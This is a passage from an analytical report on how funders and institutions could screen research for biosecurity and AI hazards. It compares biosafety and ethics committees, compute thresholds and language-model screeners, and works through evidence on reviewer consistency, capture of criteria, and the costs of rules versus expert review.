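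A public commercial model may have another drawback. Claude Fable 5, for example, has filters that pass dangerous-looking requests to a less capable model, so a screening service built on it might get the weakest reading of the riskiest papers. To avoid this, the service would need an agreement like the one that gives vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview.

The results need protection as well as the papers, because an accurate ranking of the most hazardous preprints would show a wrongdoer which ones to read, and would become more useful to them as the screener improved. Sharma and colleagues released their annotated dataset so that others could check it, which is normal scientific practice. Giving the full scores only to vetted researchers, as *Science* arranged for the data from Microsoft's toxin study, would still allow independent checks.

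## Consistency, errors, capture and volume across the cases

The eight systems handle anything from a few projects to tens of thousands of papers.

| Case | Who decides | What triggers review | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| University biosafety committees | A local committee, mostly of colleagues | Written categories of experiment | No national count of protocols |
| US pathogen review | Funding agencies, advised by expert reviewers | A list of agents from 2012, broader definitions since 2017 | 200 to 300 projects a year under the list; 4 referrals in over seven years under the 2017 test |
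| Canadian research security | Funding agencies, advised by security officials | A company partner, or a listed technology | 1,140 applications assessed in 2023–24, 24 of them referred |
| AI company publication review | Managers | Company policy, sometimes with a private list of topics | Google published over 1,000 papers in a year |
| NSA and cryptography | Authors and companies, at the NSA's request | Voluntary submission or report | Over 500 papers by 1988 |
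| NeurIPS and Stanford | Programme chairs; Stanford's AI institute | A reviewer's flag; any application for a grant | 21,575 papers in 2025; 41 proposals in the first year |
| AI thresholds and lists | Officials or the developer | A number, an ability or a listed technology | Over 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025 |
| Language models as screeners | A model, so far only in trials | Keywords, then scores | 52,713 preprints searched, 1,000 scored |

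Their records are harder to compare.

| Case | Measured disagreement | Known errors | Decider's own interests | Reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University biosafety committees | None | Some institutions had no process for getting experiments to the committee | Grants, and colleagues' goodwill | Minutes, since June 2025 |
| US pathogen review | A 12–6 vote on one paper | No coronaviruses on the 2012 list; apparently safe projects paused in 2025 | Agencies paid for the work they judged | Little so far; yearly reports promised |
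| Canadian research security | None | No published count | Good relations with universities and security agencies | Common reasons only |
| AI company publication review | None | Warnings cut from a paper that was not hazardous | Products, reputation, lead over rivals | Rarely |
| NSA and cryptography | None | A 1987 secrecy order on work already presented abroad | The NSA breaks codes as well as making them | No |
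| NeurIPS and Stanford | Two NeurIPS committees both flagged 3 of the 42 papers that either flagged | 103 of 115 uncategorised flags showed no apparent problem | Reviewers may be authors' rivals or colleagues | Partly |
| AI thresholds and lists | None | Efficient models fall below the EU's line | Companies write their own capability thresholds | Criteria usually are, evidence only in part |
| Language models as screeners | One model agreed with itself well enough on 8 of 17 criteria | Not known, for lack of expert labels | The supplier may compete with the authors | Prompts and scores released in one study |

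Few of these entries are proper measurements. Only NeurIPS had two committees review the same large set of work. Nobody has a false-negative rate for any of the eight systems, and most known false positives were found because somebody complained about them or happened to count them.

A compute threshold is probably the most consistent option, since two officials with the same figures will get the same answer. Its errors are also easy to predict. The records of case-by-case systems don't show whether they make fewer mistakes or more. Better evidence comes from fields where researchers can find out who was right.

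### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making forecasts from the same information. An expert reads a person's file and predicts, for example, whether a prisoner on parole will commit another crime. A formula adds up a few facts from the file, such as age and past offences, with weights worked out from earlier cases. In the few studies Meehl could find that checked both kinds of forecast against what happened, the formula's forecasts were usually at least as accurate as the expert's.

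In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies "have tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way". He was relying on a meta-analysis of 136 studies that Grove and colleagues published in 2000 as *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. (Meehl's preface put the experts' share at no more than 5%.) In the remaining studies, experts roughly matched the formulas, but a formula that only ties is still cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

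Sometimes a formula and an expert differ mainly in how cautious they are. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) examined formulas that help doctors diagnose disease and concluded that the formulas and doctors probably differed because they used different thresholds for calling a patient ill. It also concluded that the better method for a given disease depends on the harm from false alarms and the benefit of correct diagnoses. Similarly, a committee that flags more projects than a checklist does may be no better at recognising danger.

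Bail decisions are a closer comparison, because a judge, like a research committee, must decide whether to let something risky go ahead. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used data on about 750,000 New York City cases. They trained a program to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released before trial. Comparing the program with the judges was difficult, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

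The researchers got around this by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour they knew. They had the program choose which of these people to jail until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, then compared the results. In their simulations, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer without any increase in crime. (In the New York data, "crime" mainly meant missing a court date.)

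These results come from simulations, not a trial, and judges may have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. There is also evidence that the mistakes are not spread evenly. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a later study in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That estimate falls well short of showing that every judge should defer to a program. Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, sees inconsistency as a separate problem, because different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and the same judge varies from day to day.

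### Why hazard screening can't copy the bail study

A formula has two advantages over an expert. It treats identical files identically, and its weights come from cases with known outcomes. Hazard screeners can get the same consistency by writing down a scoring system, but they mostly can't derive its weights from known outcomes.

Suppose a funder wants a formula with six factors, such as how easily someone could repeat the work and how many people it could harm. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten examples of the rare outcome for each factor, so the funder would need about 60 projects known to be hazardous. The 10,000 projects in the worked example include only 20, and the funder doesn't know which they are. NIH's four referrals wouldn't help, because they reflect reviewers' opinions of the projects, not outcomes.

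Kleinberg and colleagues' method of comparing strict judges with lenient ones fails here for the same reason. They lacked outcomes for the people judges had jailed, but court records showed whether released defendants returned. A funder seldom has such a record even for the projects it approves, so it would usually lack the outcomes needed to score strict and lenient committees.

A funder could instead fit a formula to experts' past decisions. This would make screening more consistent but would also preserve any mistake the experts shared. If none of them had thought about computer-designed proteins, the formula would give those no weight.

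Meehl mostly compared ways of combining information, so the research supports a more modest approach in which experts still supply the information and a fixed formula combines it. For example, a biologist might rate how far a change would increase a virus's spread, and a security specialist might rate how easily someone could repeat the change. Without data on outcomes, nobody could prove that the formula's weights were right. But reviewers could see whether they disagreed about the virus or about how much its spread should matter, which a committee that only votes yes or no often can't do.

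### Committees given the same application

Ethics committees that review research on people are a good source of evidence on consistency because they resemble biosafety committees, with part-time members who read a written plan and apply loosely worded criteria. In England, the Health Research Authority coordinates 67 of them and sends the same application to several as an internal audit. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses two of these audits and a "mystery shopper" study, in which a research team took one trial to 12 committees that didn't know they were being tested.

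| Application | Committees | Decisions | Chance that two committees would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for changes, 6 refused | 51% |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 asked for changes, 5 refused | 39% |
| Two transfusion practices for premature babies | 12 | 9 eventually approved, 3 refused | 41% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the committees' decisions. For the herbal study, 54 of the 105 possible pairs of committees contain one that refused and one that didn't. These percentages are higher than the 23% to 26% at NeurIPS, but they come from three applications that weren't a random sample, and a routine application might have got the same answer from every committee. In the two audits, the committees also couldn't question the researchers, which may have made some committees stricter.

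The committees' reasons varied more than their decisions. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments on the herbal study into 130 themes, only eight of which were raised by more than half of the committees. It was not clear from the minutes why some committees refused the study while others asked for changes. By contrast, all three committees that refused the transfusion trial objected to its plan to enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Training might reduce disagreements like the one over the herbal study, but the one over the transfusion trial was about principle, and more careful reading wouldn't remove it. The biosecurity board's split over bird flu probably involved both kinds of disagreement.

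Vague written categories do not make these committees agree. US rules allow research on children that offers them no direct benefit only if the risk is "minimal" or "a minor increase over minimal". In a 2004 study, *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues asked the chairs of 188 American ethics boards to classify the risk of eight procedures using these categories. For an allergy skin test on a healthy 11-year-old, 23% of chairs chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase and 27% more than a minor increase. A single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs called minimal risk.

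The chairs disagreed even when they were given the exact risk. When they considered a drug study with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and no other side effects, 59% thought it too risky to approve without a direct benefit and 37% thought it acceptable. Shah and colleagues point out that a child faces about the same risk of death on a rush-hour car trip across town, and that the rules define minimal risk by comparison with daily life. The chairs could still disagree because the rules set no numerical limit for "a minor increase". Reviewers could easily disagree in the same way about what counts as "substantial" risk under the 2026 pathogen policy.

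The results for animal research were worse. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, asked 50 American committees for three recent protocols each and sent every protocol to a second committee. The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated, and the second committee approved most of the protocols that the first had turned down. The second reviews tended to be harsher, perhaps because the reviewers knew that nobody's project depended on them. But this did not fully explain the result, according to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a summary in the journal *Animal Welfare*. The protocols were part of the problem. The researchers report that 61% were hard to understand, had a poor design, or gave unconvincing reasons for the type and number of animals, and committees that have to guess what a researcher means will probably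 guess differently.

Committees also differ in procedure even when they agree about the project. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, describe a study of hospital improvement that needed approval at 14 sites. Twelve boards used a faster review, two held a full meeting, and 11 sites required documented consent. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* found similar variation for a study of brain injury and attributed it mostly to differences in national law, which better reviewers would not fix.

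None of these boards was looking for research that could cause a disaster, and they may disagree less about an obvious danger than about a consent form. Still, committees that differ this much over a skin test probably would not agree closely about whether a new AI method could help a terrorist. A funder should assume its committees are inconsistent until it has tested them.

### Influence over decisions and over criteria

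Someone can manipulate a screening system by influencing individual decisions or by changing the criteria behind them. Google managers intervened in an individual decision when they asked authors to make a paper's tone more positive. China's government seems to have manipulated the criteria in 2020, when it added recommendation technology to its export catalogue during the dispute over TikTok.

Someone who wants to influence decisions has to do it again for each project. This tends to leave a trail of drafts and emails, and the researchers on the losing side have a reason to complain, which is how Reuters learned about Google's reviews. But any single decision is easy to defend as an honest judgment, so outsiders would need to see many decisions to find a pattern.

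Someone who influences the drafting of a written rule has to succeed only once, because the rule applies to every later project. Suppose a committee handles 500 projects a year. A reviewer who improperly favours colleagues in 2% of them changes ten decisions. If an interested party persuades the drafters to exempt a type of research that makes up a tenth of the total, 50 projects a year escape review without any further improper behaviour. People who would gain from an exemption usually know it, but those it might harm seldom know enough to object.

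It can also be very hard to tell a captured exemption from a sensible one. The 2026 pathogen policy exempts research done only on computers, which suits AI developers but also has respectable reasons behind it. There is no sign that a company asked for the exemption, but the text might look the same if one had.

The people who know enough to draft the criteria usually work in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own capability thresholds partly because few outsiders could have done it. Excluding insiders from drafting would produce worse criteria. It is more practical to invite comments on the draft, as NIH did for its biosafety policy, publish the draft and the comments, and have someone else apply the final version.

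Public criteria are easier to correct than private ones. Anyone can read the Sanders–Casar bill, and before Congress had acted on it, critics argued that it covers current chatbots. Nobody outside Google could criticise its list of sensitive topics until employees revealed it. A crude public rule may therefore be better than a subtle private judgment when the decider has a large stake in the decision, as a company does when it reviews its own papers. The argument is weaker for a panel like Stanford's, whose members gain little from any particular decision.

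People can plan around public criteria. A developer can stop training just below a compute threshold, and a professor can resign from a listed university the month before applying. This differs from capture because the rule is still applied as written, but it can let through the same projects.

### When a written rule saves time

Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so Kaplow argues that the choice between them depends partly on how often people will use the law. The more often they will, the more sense it makes to write a rule and do the work once, in advance.

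Suppose a rule takes 2,000 hours to write and half an hour to apply to each file, while a standard takes 200 hours to write and six hours to apply. For *n* files, the total hours are

rule: 2,000 + 0.5*n*

standard: 200 + 6*n*

The two totals are equal when 5.5*n* = 1,800, or at about 327 files. The standard has the lower total for fewer files, and the rule has the lower total for more.

This assumes the rule stays useful, which is doubtful in a fast-moving field. The next table gives the total hours over five years if the standard never needs rewriting.

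| Files a year | Standard | Rule that lasts five years | Rule rewritten every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,700 | 2,125 | 10,125 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 2,250 | 10,250 |
| 400 | 12,200 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,200 | 4,500 | 12,500 |

A rule that lasts five years breaks even at about 65 files a year. If drafters have to rewrite it from scratch every year, it breaks even at about 356. Updating a rule usually takes less work than rewriting it, and with a 400-hour update each year the break-even point would be about 124.

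With these invented costs, Stanford's 41 proposals a year would be too few to justify a detailed rule. NeurIPS and the Canadian funding agencies have enough files to justify one even if they rewrite it every year. The 200 to 300 projects a year that NIH supported on listed agents fall in between, so whether a detailed rule is justified there depends on how long the list lasts. The government kept the 2012 list for about 13 years, which made it very cheap, but one drawback was that it never covered coronaviruses.

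The calculation leaves out researchers' time. At the sites Patel and colleagues studied, researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, and the boards took 14 to approve them. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the regulations may have caused some of the delay. If each applicant spends two extra hours working out what a standard means, the original break-even point falls from 327 files to 240.

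The estimate of hours saved also leaves out mistakes. With 1,000 files, the rule saves 3,700 hours. If it wrongly flags an extra 5% of them, or 50 projects, the saving disappears once each false alarm wastes more than 74 hours of somebody's time. A second look would take much less time than that, but a refused grant would waste far more. No number of saved hours would make up for missing a project that helped to start a pandemic, so saving time is a stronger reason to use a rule for sorting projects than for deciding on them.

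### The cost of reviewing what a screen flags

The first screen in the worked example flagged 517 of 10,000 projects. Expert reviews at six hours each would take about 3,100 hours, or a year's full-time work for two people at 1,600 hours each. This is about 172 hours for each of the 18 hazardous projects among those flagged, which seems worthwhile if the experts recognise them.

Reviewing ten times as many flags would take about 31,000 hours, or 19 people. Finding those people might be harder than paying them, because few understand both a specialised field and its possible misuse, and most who do have their own research. If the funder kept the same two reviewers, each file would get 36 minutes instead of six hours.

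Hazardous projects might also make up a smaller share of the extra work. Suppose AI tools let scientists write ten times as many proposals but the number of hazardous ones stays at 20. The same screen would flag about 5,000 harmless projects along with 18 hazardous ones, so only 0.36% of its flags would be right. A reviewer could work for months without seeing a real hazard, and would probably start to expect every flag to be false.

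A funder can respond by hiring more experts, narrowing the trigger or adding another cheap check between the trigger and the experts. If the extra check kept 95% of the hazards and removed 80% of the false alarms, the experts would review about 1,000 files instead of 5,000, and the check would miss one hazard on average. A language model might be able to do this job, but nobody has shown that one can do it this well.

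### Combining the two

The worked example favoured a broad first screen and a careful second one, which in practice would mean a written trigger followed by expert review. Finding out whether this combination works is harder. Published precedents, random audits and duplicate review can all help, and institutions have tried something like each of them.

The trigger should be broad because nobody later in the process sees the projects it misses. If the trigger and the experts each catch 90% of the hazards that reach them, the system catches only 81%, or about 16 of the funder's 20. Biosafety committees have used written triggers for fifty years, and the EU's compute threshold does a similar job for AI. Both miss a good deal of AI research in biology, where the hazard may be a modest-sized model or a design that exists only on a computer. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026),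 a paper on reviewing the risks and benefits of biological AI models early, defines them as models trained on substantial quantities of biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures. That definition could serve as a trigger. It would flag many harmless models, which is acceptable if a flag only leads to a conversation with an expert.

Most of the eight cases have involved expert review of the projects a trigger flags. Canada's Guidelines have the best published figures. The experts need the power to clear projects as well as stop them. Otherwise, a broad trigger effectively bans everything it flags, which is roughly what happened when NIH suspended projects in 2025.

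Precedents are the least developed part of the eight cases. None has a proper collection of them, though the biosafety committees' public minutes come close. A committee that publishes short summaries of its decisions gives researchers something to compare their plans with, and gives new members a reason to decide as the old ones did. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends publishing such summaries for ethics boards that decide when researchers may use health records without patients' consent. It reports that the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on such requests in England and Wales, has adopted this practice.

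Over time, precedents turn a standard into something more like a rule, without anyone having to foresee every case. They can also preserve an early mistake, so a committee needs to be able to overrule itself. In hazard screening, a detailed summary of a past decision might show a wrongdoer what to look for. A committee could instead publish invented cases that raise the same issue, or describe the type of project and the precaution required without naming the technique.

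Canada randomly audits unflagged work, and the 2026 pathogen policy allows such audits. Random checks rarely find a missed hazard, so auditors would probably do better to spend much of their time on projects that fell just short of the trigger.

Planted cases are more informative. The funder could mix 20 invented hazardous proposals with the real ones. If the screen caught all 20, the funder could be fairly confident that the screen misses fewer than about 14% of hazards like those. The transfusion study in England shows that researchers can run a blind test on real committees, although it used a genuine trial rather than an invented one. The funder would need to handle the invented proposals carefully, and the result would apply only to the kinds of danger their writers had imagined.

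NeurIPS has tried duplicate review twice, and England's ethics committees do it regularly. It doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it suits hazard screening better than most tests do. If the funder gave a tenth of its flagged projects to a second group of experts and the two groups disagreed on a quarter of them, the true disagreement rate would probably be between about 13% and 37%. Even that imprecise estimate is more than any biosafety committee now knows about its own consistency, and it would improve each year.

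The whole system would be fairly cheap compared with having experts read everything.

| Part | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the trigger | Once | 2,000 |
| Applying it | 10,000 projects, half an hour each | 5,000 |
| Expert review | 517 flagged projects, six hours each | 3,102 |
| Duplicate review | 52 of those, six hours each | 312 |
| Random audit | 200 unflagged projects, six hours each | 1,200 |
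| Planted cases | 20, at 16 hours each to write and review | 320 |
| Published precedents | 50 summaries, two hours each | 100 |
| Total | | 12,034 |

Six-hour reviews of all 10,000 projects would take 60,200 hours, including the time to write a standard. The mixed system takes a fifth of that time. Checking its performance through duplicate reviews, audits and planted cases takes about 1,800 hours, or 15% of the mixed system's total. A funder short of money would probably cut these checks first, but it would save very little and would again not know how often its experts disagree.

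When two groups of experts disagree, the funder needs a rule for deciding whether the project goes ahead. Stopping a project if either group objects will catch more hazards than requiring both to object, but it will also stop more harmless work. In its 2014 experiment, NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. This was generous to authors and suited a conference, where a mistake meant accepting one weak paper. For research that could cause serious harm, a third review would be worth another six hours.
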